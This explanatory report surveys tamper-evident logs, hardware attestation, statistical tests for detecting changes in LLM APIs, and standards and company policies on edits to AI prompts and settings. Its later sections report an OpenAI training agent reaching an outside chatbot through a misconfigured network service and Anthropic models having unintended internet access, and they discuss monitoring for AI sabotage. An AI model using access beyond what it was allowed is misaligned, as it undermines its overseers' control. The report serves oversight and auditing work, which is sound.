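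Storage that forbids deletion also keeps data stored by mistake, such as a customer's address pasted into a prompt. Crosby and Wallach describe a tree that allows deletions under an agreed rule. The operator labels entries, removes those that meet the rule (for example, everything older than seven years) and proves that it removed nothing else. Keeping personal data out of the log is simpler.

### When a blockchain helps

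A public blockchain is a record that many independent computers maintain together, so no single party can easily rewrite it. An operator can publish its roots there instead of sending them to witnesses. The entries stay private, and each published root takes 32 bytes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that publishing a log's root on a public blockchain is worthwhile when two organisations get into a dispute and have never agreed on a neutral third party. Suppose one company's AI agent passes a task to another company's agent, the result does damage, and each company blames the other. Neither will accept a log that the other runs, but both can read a root that was on the blockchain before the dispute began. With witnesses or a commercial timestamping service, the companies would have had to agree in advance on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues base this conclusion on a comparison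 of the designs, as their experiments did not include witnesses or timestamping services.

Cost is no longer a serious obstacle. Publishing one root would cost about $6.90 on the main Ethereum network and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. These estimates come from measuring the computing charge for each of 100 roots published on a test network and converting it to money at assumed prices. At one root a day, Alder Street would pay about $2,500 a year on the main network or less than $1 a year on the cheaper one.

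A blockchain leaves most of the earlier problems unsolved. It doesn't store the entries, so an operator that loses or withholds them can still obstruct an auditor. It can't show whether an edit was left out of the log or recorded falsely. The operator can also publish late, and nobody will notice unless someone is watching. Readers also have to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, because otherwise the operator could publish two logs from two accounts.

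For a configuration log, a few independent witnesses will usually do the same job as a blockchain. Alder Street, its auditor and its insurer know each other and can agree on five witnesses in an afternoon. Parties that don't know each other can start with a public witness network, which operators can use for free. A blockchain is worth adding if the shop expects disputes with parties it can't identify yet, or wants its roots to remain available after its witnesses have closed down.

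## Tests of logs, and of whether live settings match them

Since 2025, researchers have built and measured several tamper-evident logs. Most record actions, such as a tool call or a program opening a file, while Alder Street's configuration log records edits to the settings behind those actions. The shop makes about ten edits a day, but a busy server can produce thousands of log entries a second, so speed matters far more in the published tests than it would for the shop. The tests of tampering are more relevant because a hash works the same way whatever the entry describes.

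### Logs of actions

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) tests Nitro, which logs the requests that programs make to a computer's operating system. Nitro signs each entry immediately, because an intruder who takes over the machine could alter entries still waiting to be signed. It keeps one running tag, as in Ma and Tsudik's design, and also saves encrypted copies of the tag along the way. An auditor can recalculate these copies and find the last one that matches, which shows how much of a damaged log is still genuine.

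A log that has lost half its entries is poor evidence even if the rest are unaltered. Under seven heavy workloads, each repeated 30 times, Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2% of its entries, while QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident log, lost 31% to 98%. Adding Nitro's signing method to eAudit, a fast log that is not tamper-evident, raised eAudit's losses from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%.

The tampering test used two attacks, with 20 repeats. In one, the researchers cut off the end of a 25-entry log that an attack had produced. The other used records of a realistic intrusion through a web browser. Nitro detected the alteration every time and correctly identified the untouched entries. It saved a tag after every entry in this test, but in normal use it saves tags only occasionally, so it would locate the damage less precisely. Nitro can't protect entries written after the intruder takes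 over, or stop anyone from deleting the whole log.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) uses a plain hash chain to record the steps behind an AI-assisted conclusion, from the source document to a person's sign-off. Recording took 22 microseconds per entry, and checking 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. Nakrani made 2,000 random alterations (500 each of edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions), and the check detected all of them.

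That result is less impressive than it sounds because editing an entry always changes its hash. Repeating the test with more random edits adds almost nothing. A more dangerous attacker alters an entry and then recalculates every later hash, as Alder Street's administrator could. Nakrani excludes that attacker and leaves outside copies of the latest hash to future work. The paper also doesn't report whether any trial deleted the last entry, a deletion that a hash chain alone can't reveal.

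Bindschaedler and colleagues timed their log for AI agents on up to 10,000 simulated actions, with 30 runs of each setup. The typical entry took 48 microseconds with every protection switched on. Ordinary text logging took 20 microseconds, so the protections and the more detailed format together added about 28. The slowest 1% of entries took around 30 milliseconds because the software was closing a batch and signing its root.

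Their finding about searching may be more useful to an investigator. They planted one failed safety check in a log and searched for it by keyword, which returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search on a named field returned only the right entry. Because they planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, the difference would probably be smaller in real investigations. Still, Alder Street would benefit from giving "setting changed" and "approved by" their own fields.

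### When an entry is safely stored

A program can report that it has saved a log entry while the entry is still only in memory, where a power failure would erase it. Beshane measured the overhead of waiting until the entry is on disk. His prototype applies a fixed policy to each AI request, records the decision and returns a signed receipt showing whether the computer had confirmed the write to disk.

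With four workers sending requests, the typical decision took 142 microseconds if the entry could stay in memory and 16 milliseconds if the program waited for the disk. Waiting cut the rate from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. Adding workers didn't help, since they have to take turns writing to one ordered log. The figures come from one Apple computer, and results on other disks could differ considerably. Beshane had rebuilt the system after finding that the released prototype of an earlier version did not reproduce its published performance.

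The slow option is fast enough for Alder Street. Logging ten edits a day would take less than a fifth of a second in total, and even 240 entries a second is more than 20 million a day. Whether the shop logs an edit before or after making it live matters more. If it logs the edit afterward, a crash in between leaves a live edit with no entry. If it logs the edit first, a crash can leave an entry for an edit that never took effect. The second error is safer, and the shop can resolve it by adding another entry once the servers confirm that they have loaded the new version.

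Beshane's tests covered damaged entries, gaps in the numbering, reused request names and signatures from the wrong key. After a crash, the program discards an unfinished last entry but won't start if a complete entry is corrupt. The design doesn't defend against an administrator who replaces the program, the keys and the log together.

### A log for edits to settings

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) is the proposal closest to Alder Street's needs. It describes one log for both technical changes and the human decisions behind them. The log would record changes to prompts, sampling settings, flags and the share of users who get a version, along with approvals and waivers (permissions to depart from a rule under stated conditions).

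In one hypothetical case, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which prompt, sampling settings and flags were live that day, and who had approved them. They might never find out if the records are spread across tickets, emails and configuration files, but they could list every relevant entry in order if one log used shared identifiers. The log format could also require an approval entry before a deployment entry.

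The prototype is a small program library that writes a hash chain to a text file. Ojewale and colleagues use it to show that the idea fits into existing software, and their description includes no speed measurements or tampering trials. They say that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this works only if the auditor has a recent hash from another source. A developer also has to add the logging call to a script, so a settings change made any other way leaves no entry.

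| Log | What it records | Typical time per entry | Tampering tried | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro | Operating-system requests | Not directly comparable; up to 30 times less overhead than QuickLog2 on tasks with heavy reading and writing | Two attacks, 20 repeats, all detected | Entries after a takeover |
| AuditWeave | Steps behind a conclusion | 22 microseconds | 2,000 random alterations, all detected | Someone who recalculates the chain |
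| Agent Flight Recorder | Agents' actions | 48 microseconds | Edits, deletions, reorderings and split logs, all detected with every protection on | Actions that bypass the recorder |
| Beshane's prototype | Policy decisions on requests | 142 microseconds, or 16 milliseconds on disk | Damaged, missing and wrongly signed entries, all rejected | Restored backups and split logs |
| Ojewale and colleagues' prototype | Edits, approvals and other events | No figure | None | Edits that no script reports |

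The times come from different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. None of these tampering tests would reveal an edit that never reached the log. Jing found that even a small configuration log can lose entries if two agents write to it at once. To find edits missing from the log, the shop has to check the servers.

### Comparing live settings with approved ones

Suppose the log says that version 42 is live and has a valid approval from the finance manager. A server may still be running version 41 because an update failed, or something nobody approved because an administrator changed a value by hand. A regular comparison can find both:

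1. Each server calculates a hash of the settings it is using.
2. It sends the hash, its name and the time to a monitor that another team runs.
3. The monitor looks up which versions the log allows on that server at that time.
4. If the hash matches none of them, the monitor raises an alarm and the router stops sending customers to that server.

The server must hash the values in its memory rather than the file, because a program may read a file once at start-up and ignore later changes to it. For text that varies, such as today's date in a prompt, the server can hash the template and the rule for filling it in. If a gradual release sends version 42 to about 5% of conversations and version 41 to the rest, the monitor has to accept both versions, but it should also check that version 42's share stays near 5%.

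The right interval between comparisons depends on how long a bad edit might last. If the monitor checks once an hour and someone changes the threshold for ten minutes, the chance of catching the change is one in six. Recording the hash in every request log exposes such short changes, provided the server calculates the hash from the loaded values rather than copying the version number from the release ticket.

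This comparison would have flagged Grok's May 2025 edit at the next check if the person behind it wrote directly to the live system, but not if they used special rights to merge it into the approved version, because the hashes would have matched. It would also have missed the Claude Code length limits, since the live prompt was the one Anthropic had approved.

Beshane's prototype includes a small version of this check. It calculates the policy's hash from the same text it executes, so nobody can attach the name of one policy to the decisions of another. When the program restarts, it compares the hash with a saved value and refuses to continue if they differ. Both checks depend on the program being genuine, because a compromised server could run one set of settings and report the hash of another.

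### Servers that prove what they loaded

Attestation moves the measurement into hardware. As a server starts, a security chip or a protected part of the processor records a hash of each piece of software before it runs. It combines them in a chain much like the one in a log:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}}, H(\text{next component}))$$

The customer's device sends a random number, and the hardware signs that number together with the final value of r. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old signed statement. The device then compares r with a list of values it accepts.

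If the operator supplied that list privately, it could give one customer an altered version of the software and a list to match. A public append-only log prevents this because everyone checks against the same list. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone, works this way. The phone encrypts a request so that only servers running software listed in Apple's public log can read it. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, described in 2025, checks the server's measurement against a third-party ledger.

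Both companies built these systems mainly to show that nobody can read users' messages. This doesn't automatically say anything about prompts. For an operator like Alder Street, coverage would depend on where each setting is stored:

| Where the setting is | Does the attestation cover it? |
|---|---|
| Inside the measured software | Yes, and any edit changes the measurement |
| In a database that the software reads later | No |
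| In a signed record that the software checks before loading | Partly: only approved versions can load, but the customer can't tell which one did |
| In a record whose hash the software adds to the attestation | Yes, and the customer can tell when it changes |
| In text that the customer's app sends with each request | No |

An attested server could run exactly the published program but read its classifier's threshold, such as 0.99, from an ordinary database that the attestation doesn't cover. A router in front of that server could also send some customers to another server with a different approved model.

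Putting the settings' hash into the attestation seems best for an assistant whose prompt changes often. The shop wouldn't have to rebuild its software for each edit, and it could publish the hash while keeping the prompt private. Customers would learn that the settings had changed, but not how.

A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer would go further than attestation, but it still takes a lot of computation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method, zkLLM, takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. The paper mentions another method, TOPLOC, that needs much less computation but also requires the provider's cooperation.

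### Detecting changes from the answers

Most AI companies give customers neither attestation nor a log, so customers can only send prompts and check whether the answers have changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from two services, or from one service on two dates, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

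Asking enough questions soon becomes expensive. DailyBench, a project that ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team found that a single letter can be enough if the service returns log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. They send the prompt "x", request one token and repeat this ten times on each date. For each token i, they average the log probabilities from the first date (a_i) and the second (b_i). The test score for m tokens is the average difference:

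$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |a_i - b_i|$$

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 in March, and −0.54, −1.11 and −3.07 in April. The differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.17, so S is 0.10. To check whether chance could explain this, the software pools the 20 samples, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. If only 1% of the random splits give an S of 0.10 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

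The researchers compared this method with two others on five small open-weight models and 290 altered versions of them, made by training the models a little further, removing some weights or adding random noise. The accuracy figure below is the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would get 0.5.

| Test | Prompts, each with ten samples per side | Accuracy | Cost of one round of prompts every hour for a year |
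|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | The letter "x" | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The margins of error for the first and last tests overlap widely, so the clear advantage of log probabilities is their price. The $0.14 pays for one sample an hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours. Running the complete test every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

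The main drawback is that most services don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers' models, 164 of the 710 services that responded (23%) returned them.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheap test that needs only the answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If a small change to the model raises one token's score by δ, the probability of that token at temperature T becomes

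$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

With δ = 0.01 and a temperature of 1, p is 50.2%, which nobody would notice is not 50%. At a temperature of 0.001, p is 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces the same one.

The researchers find such prompts by sending very short random ones three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get different answers. They collect 50 reference samples for each of five of these prompts, then take three new samples of each at every check. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three samples will all agree a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed, so a single prompt would give many false alarms. All five prompts would do this in the same check only about once in a thousand checks.

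On nine small models with altered weights, this test was 0.90 accurate and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model equality testing was 0.61 accurate at about the same cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year.

The test is hard to use on some models, and this problem will probably grow. It works best at temperature 0, which developers can no longer choose on several recent commercial models. Services that hide a model's reasoning can also hide the first token it generates, which kept the researchers from running the test on two services.

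### Suspected changes in live services

Both teams also monitored real services. The first team sent hourly requests to 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and used log probabilities to identify 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the weights to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

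The second team used the tied prompts to check 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI that it had replaced a Mistral model with a newer, larger one. Two others may be related to another notice from the same company. For the other five, nobody outside the providers knows whether the model, the serving software or the hardware changed.

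Frequent checks need a strict standard of evidence. A service checked every hour gets 8,760 tests a year, and at the usual 5% significance level an unchanged service would set off about 438 false alarms. The first team therefore reported a change only if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. The second team required the new pattern to last at least four days. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) adds up evidence over time, using a statistic that lets the tester look at the result after every check without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

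Strict rules make short changes easy to miss. Grok's strange replies in May 2025 lasted only several hours. A test that checks once a day and waits four days would have missed the edit that caused them.

### Random and hardware differences

Rounding is another source of variation, besides sampling. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

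A model does billions of such additions for each token. The server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order of the additions. The next request may also run on a different type of chip. For these reasons, GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the prompt "x" moved up and down over two weeks with no sign of a lasting change.

This noise can hide real changes and suggest changes that did not happen. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried model equality testing on smaller models whose weights had been compressed. The test usually detected the compressed version about 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate of a test at the 5% level, and always less than 20% of the time. The same study found large differences between copies of one model at a reputable provider, apparently because the serving software differed.

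A tester can collect reference answers from the same service over several days, so that they include its normal variation. This helps to detect later changes, but it can't show whether the service was running the right settings to begin with.

### Checking the sampling settings

Log probabilities describe the model before the software applies the temperature, so the log-probability test would not detect a provider changing its default temperature from 0.5 to 1. The test with tied prompts would not detect the change either, because the tester sets the temperature.

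A tester who has the model's weights can compare the service with her own copy at the declared settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among many from the local copy. If the two match, every rank is equally likely. A wrong temperature would make some ranks too common.

*DiFR* (2025) discusses a stricter check in which the local copy uses the same random seed as the service, the seed being the number from which software generates its random draws. If the weights and settings also match, the two should produce almost the same tokens.

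Alder Street's refund example shows why the seed helps. The next token was "refund" with probability 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 at a temperature of 1. If the seed produces a draw of 0.80, the software picks "refund" at 0.5 but "replacement" at 1. For these three tokens, the two temperatures give different results on about 28% of draws, so five seeded draws have an 80% chance of exposing the wrong setting. Without the seed, the tester would need about 65 draws from each setup for the same chance. Rounding differences can still change a token when a draw falls very close to a boundary, so a sensible check allows a few mismatches.

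### Settings that outside tests may miss

Both of Chauvin's teams mention Grok's altered prompts as a reason for their work, but their benchmarks changed only weights. A new system prompt would probably affect the reply to "x", since the model reads the system prompt first. The experiments don't show how large a prompt edit must be for the tests to detect it. A line about refunds, for example, might barely change the probabilities after a single letter.

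The tests also go through the API, so they can't detect a change to a prompt that only an app uses, such as the prompt of Grok's bot on X.

Classifier thresholds are even harder to test, because a harmless prompt scores far below them. An operator can check its own threshold by sending messages whose scores it already knows. At Alder Street, a message that scores 0.85 should be blocked at the approved threshold of 0.80, but would pass if someone had raised the threshold to 0.99. Testing a length limit requires a long answer, so a one-token test can't check it.

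Outside tests would be more useful if providers published a dated hash of their serving configuration. When Together AI's model changed, the researchers could explain the alarm because the company had posted a notice. A customer could similarly learn from a changed hash that the provider had edited something that day. If the answers shifted while the hash stayed the same, the cause would have to be either something the hash didn't cover, such as new hardware, or an edit that bypassed the record.

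## What standards, laws and developers' own policies require

None of the main standards or laws requires a provider to publish a hash of its serving configuration. The closest requirement is in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard under which developers must release hashes of the model components they pass on to others. The standard also contains an unusually direct provision on recording edits to prompts.

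### A European standard that covers system prompts

Under provision 5.2.4-3 of the ETSI standard, developers "should" keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works. They can show this log to operators and users but don't have to. Standards like this one use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a company that keeps no log doesn't breach the provision. ETSI based the standard on a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025, which contains the same recommendation.

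Three other provisions use "shall" and cover some of the same ground:

- Developers need an audit trail that covers the operation and lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts.
- Developers and operators have to address the security risks that arise when they add or update a setting.
- Both need tools to track, authenticate and secure their assets and to manage versions of them.

An assessor could reasonably argue that an audit trail of a prompt's lifecycle must include edits to the prompt. If so, recording prompt changes is mandatory, and the weaker "should" matters mainly for other settings, such as a classifier threshold.

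Alder Street both adapts a model and runs it, so the standard would count it as a developer and an operator. To raise its refund limit from £50 to £60, it would have to consider the security risk and keep the edit under version control, but it would not need a second person's approval. The risk assessment would cover the intended £60 limit, so it could easily miss that the engineer had typed 600. The standard also recommends being able to restore a known good state, which would help once someone noticed the mistake. Nothing in the standard would reveal that an administrator had rewritten the audit log.

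The standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

### Stricter controls in an older US catalogue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. Its rules on changes are stricter than ETSI's, though it doesn't mention system prompts. Agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much damage a failure could do, and the rating determines which controls they start from.

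For moderate and high-impact systems, control CM-3 requires the organisation to review each proposed change, approve or reject it with security in mind, and keep a record. High-impact systems also need automated tools that block a change until it has the required approvals. Control CM-5(4) requires two people to authorise a change before it takes effect, but it isn't in any of the three standard sets of controls, so an agency has to choose to add it.

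The catalogue similarly requires every system to protect audit records from unauthorised modification and deletion. High-impact systems must also protect the records' integrity cryptographically and store copies on a physically separate system. Together, these measures are close to a hash chain with an outside copy, although the agency might control both systems.

For AI assistants, the weak point of CM-3 is its first step, in which the organisation decides which types of change to control. An agency that lists software and network settings but leaves out its chatbot's prompt could follow every later step and never review a prompt edit.

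### The EU's AI Act and substantial modifications

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its logging rule covers only systems classed as high-risk, such as tools that screen job applicants. Alder Street's assistant would almost certainly fall outside it. Article 12 (*Record-Keeping*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a new risk or a "substantial modification" of the system. The article does not require a record of who edited a setting or who approved the edit, and it has no rule about tampering. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications as part of their quality management.

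Companies must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which could be too short if a setting was wrong from the start. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the first five months of evidence.

A change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. The provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment, which is the check that a high-risk system undergoes before it goes on the market. The change also either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and someone adds a line to its system prompt without having planned for it:

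| New line in the prompt | Probably a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| "Keep each summary under 100 words." | No, if the rankings stay the same |
| "Rank applicants lower if they have gaps in their employment." | Yes, if it makes the tool discriminate unlawfully |
| "Also rank current staff for redundancy." | Yes, because the tool now has another purpose |

A provider can plan for ordinary edits by describing, in the original assessment, which parts of the prompt it expects to change and how it will test each version. It then needs a version history to show that it followed that plan.

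A change by the model's vendor is harder to plan for. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) that a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model is responsible for the finished tool's compliance. Working with a bank, they developed a compliance checklist for a tool that uses such a model without further training, and found that the builder may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the vendor. If the vendor changed a classifier or a default setting, the tool might stop complying even though the builder's log showed no edits.

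The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the supporting standards were late. Under that proposal, the duties would start no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### Two draft standards for logs

Two of the late standards concern logging. In May 2026 CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, sent out the draft standard prEN 18229-1 for comment (CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*), with publication planned for May 30, 2027. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the parts of the Act it covers. The other, ISO/IEC 24970, is a draft international standard that prEN 18229-1 relies on. National bodies voted on it between November 2025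 and February 2026. Publication is planned for June 14, 2027 (CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

ISO/IEC 24970 requires each organisation to identify its own needs for integrity and confidentiality, and a company could decide that ordinary access controls meet them. Tamper evidence is optional, since checking logs for tampering is one of several steps that logging "can include". According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the organisation's own governance rules also determine who may delete logs.

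Under this draft, most events that trigger a log entry are things the system does or encounters, such as errors, unusual inputs, attacks and gradual changes in the model's behaviour, so the log is closer to a request log than to an audit log of edits.

prEN 18229-1 comes closer to change management. It has a clause on log protection and a separate category for events that may indicate a substantial modification. It also explains traceability as being able to verify from the logs that a system was operating in line with the version placed on the market. To allow that, a log would have to identify the settings in use as well as the questions and answers.

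Two details of the draft would help with failures like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which would cover a classifier that unexpectedly stops raising flags. Where harm would be irreversible, the company also has to keep its logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

### Rules for the most capable models

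The EU and California both regulate developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company meets both sets of rules, including after a model's release. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI will update a model's report if it has reason to believe its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. It also considers every six months whether its most capable models need an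 updated report.

Giving a model access to a powerful new tool could therefore require a new report, but rewording the system prompt rarely would. The EU code has signatories include the system prompt in the model report they give to regulators, but that copy doesn't record later edits.

The rules also concern much larger harms than most bad edits cause. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The instruction that made Claude Code worse at programming would fall far short of that threshold. A flag that turned off biological-weapons classifiers might well undermine the developer's reasons for accepting a model's risks, but the developer would update its report only after discovering the flag.

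OpenAI promises to record material changes to the framework in a changelog, with reasons, and to publish them within 30 days. The framework contains no similar promise for system prompts. It lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased model weights, because the main concern with those is theft.

The table compares what these texts require for edits to settings:

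| Text | Covers system prompts by name | Second approver | Tamper-evident log |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | No | No |
| NIST SP 800-53 | No | Approval for moderate and high-impact systems; a two-person rule is optional | Cryptographic protection for high-impact systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | No | No | No |
| prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Not as a category of event | Outside its scope | Has a clause on log protection |
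| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Not as a trigger for logging | Outside its scope | Optional check |
| OpenAI's framework | No | Only for access to weights | No; detailed logging for weights |

A company that wanted a log of prompt changes, a two-person rule and cryptographic protection for audit records would have to combine texts. It could take the log from ETSI and the other two from NIST.

### Anthropic's plans for central records

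Anthropic's most relevant plan is to establish "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027, a goal set in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic wants AI to analyse the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. If the records included edits to live prompts and flags, this analysis might catch an unauthorised change within minutes. However, the published goal is about development, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it covers every setting of its live products or whether the records will be tamper-evident.

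Analyzing records matters as much as keeping them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that the company noticed only during a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Anthropic warns that its roadmap goals can change, and several have. In May 2026 it postponed a security research deadline from May 15 to September 30 to move the staff to more urgent work. In October it retired a goal on checking its training against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. It also finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards almost three months early. The plan for central records seems serious, but its date is uncertain.

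Anthropic has completed a project that comes closer to the attestation that Apple and Meta offer. Its *Previous goals* describes a prototype, running on live traffic, that checks whether an answer came from a specific set of model weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. The check would help against an attacker who secretly replaced the model, but a check of the weights alone would still pass if the attacker edited only the system prompt, because the weights would be unchanged.

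Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists monitoring of pull requests among its safeguards against sabotage by AI models. Anthropic could catch a harmful prompt edit this way only if the edit went through a code repository. In April, Anthropic promised more specifically to evaluate every change to Claude Code's prompt, but that promise covers only one product.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. This resembles an approval gate, but it applies to moves between stages, and editing the system prompt of a model that is already public is not such a move.

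Some of the other measures apply directly to serving configuration. For example, when staff start using a new model in their work, it runs with the same classifier configuration for cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public version. Such a rule would have prevented the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms if software had enforced it on every route to the model.

OpenAI also has a central control for research jobs that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. It is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. If the control fails, frontier models in research stop producing output. Passing Alder Street's customers to staff when the classifier settings are missing follows the same principle.

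Monitoring can limit the damage from a bad setting. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking. Checking the network settings before the job started might have prevented the connection.

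### Policies at Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have also published safety policies for their most advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies with such policies, out of 20 that had committed to writing one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its first review in 2024 that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A new model may cross such a threshold, but an edit to a prompt or a refund limit generally won't, so these policies are unlikely to contain rules on everyday edits.

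Google's configuration review, Meta's canary tests and xAI's promises after the May 2025 incident are more relevant, though only xAI's promises are specifically about prompts.

### How much outsiders have checked

A company can promise a control, describe it as existing practice, or let somebody else test it. The main statements differ in this respect:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluations for every change to Claude Code's prompt | Commitment |
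| Anthropic: central records of critical development work | Commitment with a target date |
| Anthropic: prototype that ties answers to model weights | Described practice |
| OpenAI: safety review between stages | Described practice |
| OpenAI: monitoring of its models | Described practice; outside assessment began in November 2026 |
| OpenAI: multi-party approval for access to weights | Described practice; outside auditors assess its security controls in general |
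| Google: review of configuration supplied at deployment | Described practice |
| Meta: canary tests for settings | Described practice, with published test results |
| xAI: prompt review that staff can't skip | Commitment |
| xAI: public prompts | Partly checked; outsiders can read them but can't confirm that they match the live ones |

OpenAI's outside assessment is the most promising of these checks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme has rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A review of safeguards could naturally include prompt edits, since an edit can weaken a safeguard without changing the model.

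Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators and plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not and recommends that it request one next time.

OpenAI also undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which accountants test whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. These audits normally cover change management, so they may be the closest thing to an independent test of approval gates. But the company writes the description of the system that auditors examine, and if it leaves out system prompts, a clean result provides no evidence about them.

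There seems to be no public survey of how many AI companies require a second person to approve a prompt edit. METR's count covers published policies, which may differ from what engineers do. An auditor could find out at one company with a fairly small sample. If a share b of edits skipped approval, the chance of finding at least one of them among n randomly chosen edits is about

$$1 - (1 - b)^n$$

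If 5% of edits bypassed the approval system (b = 5%), a random sample of 59 edits has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should draw the sample from changes seen on the live servers, because the approval system's own records would not include the edits that bypassed it.
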